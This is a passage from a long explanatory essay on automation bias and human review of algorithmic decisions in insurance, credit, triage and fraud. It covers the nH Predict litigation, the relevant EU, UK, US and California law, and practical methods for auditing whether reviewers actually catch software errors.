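The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) drew on more than 280,000 pages from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. The subcommittee's majority staff warned that reviewers may feel pressure to rubber-stamp software recommendations. They also called the data troubling whether software or people made the decisions, so the report does not establish that nH Predict caused the rise. These refusal rates cover requests to start care, whereas the 1% target applied to how long care lasted.

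Later figures suggest that the high denial rate did not depend on the algorithm. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, according to a letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). If the company's date is right, the denial rate did not fall after coordinators stopped using the tool. Other software may have replaced it, and one month is a small sample, but the comparison is a reason to examine the insurer's policies as well as its algorithm.

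The same letter cites a federal inspector's finding that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that patients or providers appealed. The company says that only physicians can issue denials. If so, physicians had approved the denials that the company later reversed, which shows that a physician's signature is weak evidence that a denial was sound. The figure does not mean that 99.7% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals may have included new medical records.

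### The evidence a court has asked for

Patients and families have sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth. The central question in their contract claims is whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In its March 2026 *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left open whether nH Predict had decided coverage and specified which documents the companies had to hand over.

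The list is a good guide to what is needed to assign responsibility in a chain like this one. It includes documents on what the developers meant the algorithm to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. It also covers the appraisal, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, the savings the group expected from buying naviHealth, and the work of the company's internal AI review board. The court did not require the source code or the underlying data, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the promise in the contract.

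The companies must produce many of these records from 2017 onwards, which would make it possible to compare how staff worked before and after nH Predict was introduced. No court has yet ruled on the main question. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the companies to amend their answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October 2026 to disclose their experts.

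### Delegation, blame and dishonesty

In an experiment published by Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel in 2019, people divided money between themselves and others, deciding jointly with either another person or a computer. Whether the partner was a person or a computer made no significant difference to how selfishly they chose. People who share a decision with software may therefore behave much as they would on a committee, at least when they can see exactly what each choice does.

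Handing over the whole task can have a larger effect. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. Nearly everyone was honest when they reported the result themselves. Most cheated when they could have a machine report for them and only had to set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. They cheated less when they had to give the machine explicit rules, apparently because a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without stating it.

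A numerical target for staff could work in a similar way. A manager who requires patients' stays to be within 1% of the estimated length never has to tell anyone to discharge a patient who still needs antibiotics. This is only an analogy, because the participants delegated to machines, whereas a human coordinator can object. But it is a reason to judge managers by what their targets predictably lead people to do, as well as by their written instructions.

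How much outsiders blame someone for a decision can depend on the software's output. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in an imaginary case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. More of them sided with the patient if the radiologist had rejected an AI's correct flag than if the AI had also missed the abnormality. Telling them how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect.

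The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, since a radiologist who received a warning had more reason to look again. It becomes unfair if most of the software's flags are false, because a careful radiologist must reject many of them and will occasionally be wrong. The jurors didn't see the many flags that the radiologist had rightly dismissed, only the one that mattered. A reviewer who expects to face such a jury has the same incentive to accept doubtful flags as the doctor faced with a harmless thyroid nodule.

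### Whether accountability makes people check more

Holding people accountable is supposed to make them more careful as well as to settle who was at fault. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with their simulated flight task. Participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors caused by the automation. But in the earlier simulator study, telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots may already feel highly accountable, which would leave less room for improvement, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

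Sterz and colleagues argue that accountability can help or harm oversight. Having to justify a decision may encourage a reviewer to gather more information. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, and doubts she can defend the override, she may accept a recommendation she believes is wrong. They did not test this, but Kentucky's judges became more lenient once they had an official recommendation to point to.

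The effect probably depends on what people have to answer for. According to the former employees, naviHealth's managers logged coordinators' conversations, tracked their figures each month and asked why patients had stayed past the predicted date. This made coordinators accountable for matching the algorithm, which gave them a reason not to look for its errors. An organisation that wants reviewers to catch errors should ask them to explain a random sample of all their decisions, including those where they agreed with the software.

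## What the law requires of the reviewer and the organisation

Most legal duties for these decisions fall on organisations. A loan officer who confirms a wrong refusal will rarely be taken to court personally, although a clinician may be. Which organisation has which duty depends partly on whether the law treats the software's output or the person's confirmation as the decision.

### When a score counts as the decision

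Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, even if nobody objects. It allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

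*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from a lender's refusal to give a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lenders who bought its scores made the decisions.

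The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it. A bureau in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions to produce scores lawfully.

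The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The court set no percentage. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of every 1,000 applicants whose bureau score is below its cut-off. That rate looks like "almost all cases", but does not by itself show that the score decided them. The bank could have officers judge a random sample of these files without the score. If they would refuse 950 of 1,000 anyway, the score changes little. If they would refuse only 600, the score plays a large part in the refusals, however the bank describes its role. No court has prescribed this test, but it would be better evidence than a statement that officers are free to disagree.

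The judgment concerned a score that one company sold to another. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) extend its reasoning in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, arguing that a decision can still be automated when the person responsible has real power to change it, if the outcome was decisively based on the software's output. On that reading, a bank could not avoid Article 22 by having an officer confirm its own model's refusals. The same argument could apply to a nurse who almost always accepts the recommended urgency level, although the judgment does not settle that.

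The GDPR treats fraud checks somewhat differently. Its preamble names fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. The authorising law must contain the safeguards, so a bank or benefit agency still cannot skip them.

Article 22 still applies in its current form, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights campaign group. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times'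 *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### What the organisation must tell the person

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The company that produced the assessment told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested she was creditworthy.

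The CJEU held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had instead thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

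For the woman with the paid-off debt, an explanation of this kind might read: "Without the €600 debt to a furniture shop, your estimated risk would have been 7% instead of 12%." She would then know which record to dispute. The explanation would be less useful if every record were correct but the model gave one too much weight. In the FCA's credit experiment, when participants saw all the available data, they were better at noticing a relevant fact the algorithm had ignored than when they saw only the facts it had used. The GDPR gives applicants a separate right to a copy of their data, so she should ask for that as well as the explanation.

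Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. A national law cannot exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a rule.

This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions, so if a bank adds an officer who really decides, its applicants may be entitled to less information about the algorithm than before. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will partly close that gap. Once the rules on high-risk systems apply, a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made it.

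American law avoids the problem because the lender's duty to explain a refusal applies whether a person or a program made it. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal and must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. A statement that she failed to reach a qualifying score, or that the lender applied its internal policy, is not specific enough.

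A second American statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the refusal is based on a credit bureau's report. The lender must name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used and the main factors behind the score, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents. If she disputes them, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

The notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, the bureau may have made a decision and may have to explain it. The American route may well be quicker for correcting a wrong record, because the applicant learns from the refusal notice where to look. If the problem is a badly designed score, she has a stronger claim under European law against the company that designed it.

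### What makes human involvement meaningful

The UK and California both have recent rules on what a reviewer has to do before a decision stops being automated.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". To judge this, an organisation must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The Act lets the government define meaningful involvement more closely in regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had already provided much of the detail in its guidance on AI. It expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and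 competence to go against the recommendation. The guidance also warns explicitly about automation bias.

California's privacy agency completed its regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses already using this technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

| | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|
| When the special rules apply | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Technology makes a significant decision without human involvement as the regulations define it |
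| What the reviewer must know | Enough to interpret and challenge the recommendation (guidance) | How to interpret and use the output |
| What the reviewer must examine | The input data and other relevant factors (guidance) | The output and any other information relevant to the decision |
| What power the reviewer needs | Authority to go against the recommendation (guidance) | Authority to make or change the decision |
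| What people get if the rules apply | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

A loan officer who sees only the recommendation "refuse" and has no access to the file would probably fail both standards. An officer who has four minutes to review a 60-page file is harder to classify, because he may examine other information, as California requires, and still not reach the page with the receipt.

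Both standards concern what the reviewer knows, does and is allowed to do, but neither sets a minimum for how many wrong recommendations the reviewer must catch. The physicians in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment would arguably have met either standard, yet they changed correct answers to match the wrong ones given by a failing AI. Meeting the legal test for involvement therefore does not show that the review catches errors.

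The consequences of failing the test are milder in Britain than in the EU. The 2025 Act allows most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides the safeguards, and keeps stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A British lender therefore has less reason than a German one to pretend that an officer decides. It can admit that the decision is automated and give applicants a proper way to challenge it. The drawback is that more applicants will get their first refusal from a machine and have to ask for a person to review it.

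California's rules list lending and healthcare among the significant decisions, but the underlying privacy law exempts much of the information that federal financial and medical privacy statutes already cover. Many bank loans and hospital triage decisions may therefore fall outside the rules.

### The AI Act's duty to enable awareness

The AI Act regulates the system and its oversight, whether or not a person makes the final decision. For high-risk systems, it divides the duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer.

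Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*, their guide for hospitals, that fines for breaching the duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

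Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, and they find nothing in its drafting history to explain why it leaves out others, such as algorithm aversion. A provider worried about Article 14 might therefore design its system to encourage doubt, which could lead reviewers to reject good advice. Those errors would harm the deployer and the people affected.

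They also argue that the Act should not place the duty on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training, and what happens to staff who disagree with the system, all of which can contribute to automation bias. Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is plausible to read the duty into the deployer's obligation to provide training and support, but no court has confirmed this.

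Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply with Article 14 just by adding a sentence to the manual about people's tendency to trust computers too much, because the article requires oversight to be effective. The mixed results of the earlier experiments on training and general warnings partly support their argument. Awareness of the tendency may help a reviewer, but it may not be enough to protect the person whose case she decides.

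Enforcement will be difficult because a regulator would have to show that over-reliance occurred. One wrong confirmation hardly ever shows this, since the reviewer may have made the same mistake without the recommendation. Repeating the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive, and for some decisions, such as who deserves a job interview, nobody can establish the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators and courts to depend on psychologists who examine the conditions of review. If the logs show that an officer confirmed 300 refusals in an hour, an expert can say that the officer did not read the files, without knowing which refusals were wrong.

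They propose that the technical standards that accompany the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and should cover deployers as well as providers. This would let the requirements change as the evidence does. It would also leave a small lender unsure of what it has to do this year, though the regularly updated checklist they also suggest might reduce that uncertainty.

### Credit, triage and fraud under Annex III

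These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III to the Act lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, and its fifth point covers credit, triage and fraud in different ways.

| What the system does | Treatment under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Assesses a person's creditworthiness or sets a credit score | High-risk |
| Detects financial fraud | Excepted from the credit entry |
| Helps a public authority decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits | High-risk |
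| Classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatch or triages emergency patients | High-risk |

A bank's credit model and its payment-fraud model can use the same customer's data, and either can leave her without money, but the oversight duties apply only to the credit model. There is a practical reason to exempt fraud models, since a bank has to stop a stolen card within seconds and cannot have an employee review each payment. That reason is much weaker when an account stays frozen for three weeks. The GDPR still applies to such a freeze, so the customer may be able to argue that it was an automated decision that significantly affected her.

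The exception does not clearly cover benefit fraud. If an authority uses an AI system to decide whether to reclaim someone's benefits, the system falls under the separate entry for public benefits, even if the authority calls it fraud detection.

The Act might still not have covered the worst cases described earlier. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS applied rules that people had written, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out such rules. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that even SCHUFA's scoring system meets the definition. A simple formula can do as much harm as a learning model, so the GDPR may protect more people here than the Act does.

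A provider can claim that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports an assessment that a person has already made. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exemption because a supporting recommendation can still sway the person, and because providers assess for themselves whether they qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which narrows the gap. Predicting whether an individual will repay is profiling, so lenders will find the exemption hard to use.

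Hospital software is also high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. Dennstädt and colleagues place symptom checkers on hospital websites in the lower "limited risk" category, but a checker that qualifies as such a device would be high-risk.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the regulation database Digital Policy Alert. According to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review, it postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Guides written before the change, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, give August 2026 as the deadline. A hospital whose triage tool falls into both categories would be wise to plan for 2 December 2027.

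Systems already on the market before the relevant date will mostly be exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore use an old credit model for years without meeting the new oversight requirements. The delay may suit hospitals, since only 26% of the hospital representatives in an EU survey cited by Dennstädt and colleagues felt ready.

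### Who pays for the harm

Someone who has lost money through a wrong credit decision in the EU can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if she can show that an organisation broke the regulation and that this caused her damage, which can include distress. If the credit bureau and the bank were both involved in the same unlawful processing and both responsible for the damage, she can claim the full amount from either, and they then divide the cost between themselves. A wrong prediction is not in itself a breach, so an estimated 12% risk of default can be lawful even for an applicant who would have repaid.

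In medicine, the injured patient usually has to prove negligence. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have supported what the clinician did, and whether that view stands up to logical analysis. American courts ask broadly similar questions about the standard of care. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, but neither following the software nor rejecting it is a complete defence. A nurse who accepts the software's rating of "level 4" for a patient with a drooping face and slurred speech could be negligent, because a competent nurse would recognise a stroke. If the signs were subtle and the software was usually reliable, she would have a much better defence.

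Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that the standard-of-care test rewards doctors for staying close to usual practice. A doctor who follows unusual AI advice has departed from the standard of care if the patient is harmed, but she has still met it if she ignores unusual advice that was right. So the safest legal course is to use the software only to confirm what she would have done anyway, which loses much of its value.

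In an experiment that Kevin Tobia and colleagues published in 2021, 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard dose, accepting that advice reduced the doctor's risk of liability. Giving the standard dose brought no similar protection when the doctor had to reject the AI's recommendation of an unusual dose to do so. This result, along with the finding that mock jurors blamed radiologists for dismissing a correct flag, suggests that a doctor who overrides software may take a legal risk even when she follows normal practice. These were short written cases without lawyers or expert witnesses, so the effect could be smaller in a real trial.

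The nurse will often not have to pay damages herself, because employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work, but she may still face a disciplinary hearing.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, and can ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove.

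Under the directive, a manufacturer owes an injured patient the same compensation even if someone else, such as the nurse who accepted its product's wrong recommendation, contributed to the harm. The court must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. If a company knows that hurried nurses accept its recommendations without checking, it may struggle to argue that the product was safe because nurses were supposed to check. This is an inference from the directive's wording, and courts have not yet applied it.

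One wrong recommendation will not prove a defect, since nobody can expect triage software to be right every time. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan or a frozen account. The Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. That leaves the borrower with data protection law, contract law and her country's negligence law.

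### Green's case against oversight rules

Many of these laws are based on the assumption that a system is safer when a person can intervene. Ben Green, who ran the loan experiments with Yiling Chen, disputed this in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies from several countries. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that staff keep the discretion to overrule the software, and some required staff involvement to be meaningful.

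His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require of them. In the research he cites, reviewers defer to wrong advice, override correct advice and fail to tell the two apart, with or without explanations. His second objection is that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer every criticism of its model by pointing out that a caseworker has the final say. When the model harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker, much as naviHealth's coordinators took the anger of patients' families.

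Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar complaint about newer American state laws. He reports that in his own experiments, people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, but the pattern is a reason not to judge oversight by how well it works in the first week.

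Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Suppose a benefit agency wants to use a model to send 10,000 fraud notices a year. It knows that 12% of the accusations would be wrong but promises that caseworkers will catch the mistakes. Green's test would require the agency to check this first, perhaps on 500 old cases that include 60 known errors. If caseworkers caught nine of the 60, the agency could expect them to stop about 180 of the year's 1,200 wrong accusations. It would then have to defend the other 1,020 in public, improve the review or drop the plan. Amsterdam did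 something similar when it tested Smart Check on real applications and then abandoned it.

The objection to weakening the existing rules is that people would lose protections, such as the right to a hearing, that do not depend on reviewers being good at spotting errors. The SCHUFA judgment also shows that a ban on solely automated decisions can expose nominal oversight instead of legitimising it, because the CJEU examined how much the score influenced the bank. Without Article 22, the credit bureau could have continued to tell applicants that the bank had made the decision.

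Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that lawmakers put people into automated processes for many reasons, including correcting errors, keeping the service running during a breakdown, protecting dignity and having somebody to hold liable. A reviewer who fails at one may succeed at another, so the three wanted laws to state what the person is there to do. In 2024, Johann Laux accepted that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated and proposed checks on them, such as limited terms, decisions by several people and a duty to give reasons.

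Green's criticism seems strongest where an organisation offers human review as proof that its system is safe, and weakest where the law gives someone a right to be heard. The law could require a lender to show through testing that its officers catch errors before it counts their review as a safeguard, and still give every applicant the right to put her case to someone who can change the decision.

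Green designed his test for governments, and it does not fully apply to a private bank, which has no voters to approve its credit model. A financial regulator could demand the same evidence, but without the public debate that Green considers essential. The test would also work only if the people approving a system see accurate evidence about it. Robodebt, for example, went to an elected government's cabinet in a proposal that did not mention income averaging.

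## Checking a review process that is already running

Green's test applies before an agency adopts an algorithm, but many organisations already use one. An auditor checking such a process has to find out what reviewers do when the recommendation is wrong. The PCAOB, which supervises the auditors of American companies, addressed reviews of financial accounts in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). The alert warns that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review works, and that auditors cannot infer that a control works just because they found no errors.

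### 1. Establish whether reviewers can disagree

The auditor should begin by mapping which cases reach a person at all. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are. For the cases that do reach a loan officer, four checks take a few days:

- **Time.** An experienced officer works through 20 files without a deadline. If she needs nine minutes a file and her colleagues get four, they can fully read at most 44% of their files.
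- **Evidence.** The auditor sits at an officer's screen and tries to find the document that would expose a wrong debt record.
- **Authority.** The auditor follows 30 past overrides to the end. If supervisors reversed most of them without giving a reason, the officers' power to disagree is largely nominal.
- **Consequences.** The auditor compares the pay, appraisals and shifts of officers who override often with those of their colleagues.

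The last check should include targets that aren't about overrides, such as the number of files closed per hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a condition for real authority: overriding must not harm a reviewer's career under such a target.

It also helps to ask each reviewer who would act if the system went wrong. When Gaube and colleagues used a hiring process to test their template for documenting oversight, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two formally designated overseers.

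### 2. Compare override rates with the software's error rate

Suppose an officer has reviewed 200 recommendations and overridden none. Her long-run override rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because the 95% upper limit after no events in n cases is roughly 3/n. If the software is known to be wrong in 5% of such cases, she is probably catching no more than 30% of its errors (1.5 / 5). If it is wrong in only 0.5%, 200 files would contain one error on average, so her record is almost no evidence of whether she catches errors.

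*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software review, makes a stronger claim, that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. That goes too far when the number of cases is small. Even in a large sample, an override rate near zero shows that errors are getting through but not why. The officer may have read every page and found nothing that exposed the errors. She may also have had a wrong record corrected and the application rescored, then accepted the new recommendation, which would appear in the log as agreement.

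Averages can hide very different behaviour. Suppose three officers each review 300 "refuse" recommendations, 100 in each band:

| Overrides per 100 cases | Just over the threshold | Further over | Far over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Officer B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Officer C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B both override 7% overall. A's pattern is what we would expect from an officer who weighs new evidence against the score, since a little favorable evidence is enough to change a close case. B may be ignoring the score, or she may be good at spotting errors in applicants' records, which can push a sound applicant far over the threshold. The reasons she recorded in her files should help show which. The comparison is fair only if the bank assigns files at random, because an officer who gets all the self-employed applicants will have different errors to find.

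Comparisons between times of day need the same caution. If officers override 8% of 400 recommendations in the morning and 3% of 400 in the late afternoon, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A different mix of files is a likely explanation, though, unless officers review them in random order. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest further signs of fading attention: reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, complex cases take no longer than simple ones, and reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that tracking these signs is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data in appraisals.

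A high override rate is a warning too. In 1997 the OCC, an American bank regulator, listed "excessive overrides" among its concerns about how banks used credit scores. The OCC withdrew that guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), but the concern still seems sound. Frequent overrides may mean that the model is poor, that officers disagree with the threshold, or that they are making exceptions for people they like.

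### 3. Seed known errors

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners more directly. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the object was inserted. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

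*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport. Screeners who found more of the projected images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than for the projected images, possibly because some projected images look artificial. A reviewer who catches 90% of seeded cases may therefore catch fewer of the real ones.

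A bank could adapt the method by placing fictitious applications, or closed ones with known outcomes, among the day's files with a wrong recommendation attached. Baggage screening has a natural safeguard, because the real bag is still there to examine once the false image disappears. A bank or hospital has to build its own:

- The seeded file belongs to no living applicant, and nobody changes the recommendation on a real person's open case.
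- The software blocks every consequence of the decision, including letters, payments, account freezes and searches at a credit bureau.
- Someone outside the review team keeps a register of seeded files and checks each evening that all of them have been closed.
- Seeded files stay out of the data used to train the model or report its performance.

In emergency triage, an invented patient could delay a real one, so the tests belong in simulation sessions with off-duty staff. A fraud team can seed test cases in its live queues if it has the capacity, but none should lead to a call to a real customer.

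The number of seeded errors matters a great deal. If reviewers catch a share p of n errors, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Catching 10 of 20 seeded errors gives an estimated catch rate of 50%, with a range of roughly 28% to 72%. Catching 50 of 100 narrows that range to roughly 40% to 60%. An officer who reviews 150 files a week, 2% of them seeded, would need about 33 weeks to see 100 errors. A team of ten would see that many in just over three weeks, so early results should usually be reported for the team rather than for individual officers.

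In the airport data, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences for the person, and reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images. Easy tests need more images to tell screeners apart. As average scores rose over the four years, the number needed for 0.7 went from 93 to 189, because nearly everyone was close to the maximum.

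Seeded files should include right recommendations as well, or a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two results in a standard measure of how well someone tells errors from sound work:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases rejected),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of sound recommendations has a d′ of 1.64. One who catches 70% but rejects 30% has a d′ of 1.05. The second reviewer looks better if the auditor counts only errors caught, but she is worse at telling the two apart. Gan and Gan also note that a test measures only the kinds of error it contains. Officers who spot every misspelt name may still miss a model that gives old debts too much weight.

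Reviewers who expect tests may do better than they would in an office without them, which affects how an auditor should read the results. The airport screeners knew they were being tested, and the tests were meant partly to keep them alert, since people tend to miss things they rarely see. This is less of a problem for a bank that keeps seeding files, because its officers work under the same expectation every day. Punishing low scores would give officers a reason to learn what seeded files look like. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

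A past fault in an algorithm's scores can serve as an unplanned test of its reviewers, as the faulty child-welfare scores did for De-Arteaga and colleagues. An auditor should ask whether the organisation has had a similar fault and kept the data.

### 4. Hide some recommendations and reopen unflagged cases

Seeded errors show whether reviewers catch mistakes. To measure how much the software influences reviewers, the auditor can hide its recommendation in a random sample of real cases, much as the trial with Spanish family physicians did in simulated cases. Suppose the software recommends refusing 600 applicants, and officers refuse 92% of the 300 for whom they can see the recommendation and 70% of the 300 for whom it is hidden. Showing the recommendation then raises refusals by an estimated 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 28.

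That figure does not show whether the influence is good. To judge that, the auditor needs outcomes or the conditional reliance measures described earlier. The test also fails if officers can guess the hidden recommendation, for instance because the file arrives in a queue labelled "probable refusals". Where hiding the recommendation could hurt someone, the reviewer can record a first decision and then see the recommendation before anything takes effect. The auditor should then analyse the first decision.

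Hidden cases also show whether staff can still do the work unaided. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed, so the fall does not prove that the doctors lost skill, but a hospital that never measures unaided work would not notice such a fall.

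Neither test covers cases that the software never flagged. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends reviewing a random sample of them to estimate how many contain missed problems. Suppose a hospital re-examines the records of 400 patients whom the software rated "non-urgent" and finds that 8 needed urgent care. If 10,000 patients receive that rating in a year, about 200 of them probably needed urgent care, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 390.

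Missed fraud is harder to check for because fraud is so rare. In the earlier example, 50 of the 99,000 unflagged payments were fraudulent. Finding no fraud in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged payments should not reassure an auditor, because the upper limit on the fraud rate would still be 0.3%, or 297 payments, almost twice the 150 frauds that the system caught. The auditor can also check payments just under the threshold, where missed fraud is more likely, but should report those separately, because their fraud rate does not apply to the other unflagged payments.

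The same paper advises sampling cases in which the two sides agreed, because both may have made the same error. Whoever rereads them should not see the earlier verdicts. The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. In the long term, he would have experts audit random samples instead of relying on a clinician to check every recommendation. Such audits could find a faulty system sooner, but they would not help a patient whose case fell outside the sample.

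### 5. Monitor the model separately

A reviewer sees too few cases to notice a gradual decline. Suppose a model predicts that 8% of a group of borrowers will default, and the true rate has risen to 12%. An officer who approved 25 of them would expect two defaults and see three. Across 1,000 loans, the bank would expect 80 and see 120, which is far outside what chance would produce. (Most of the physicians who worked with a failing AI did not mention its decline either, and it failed much faster.)

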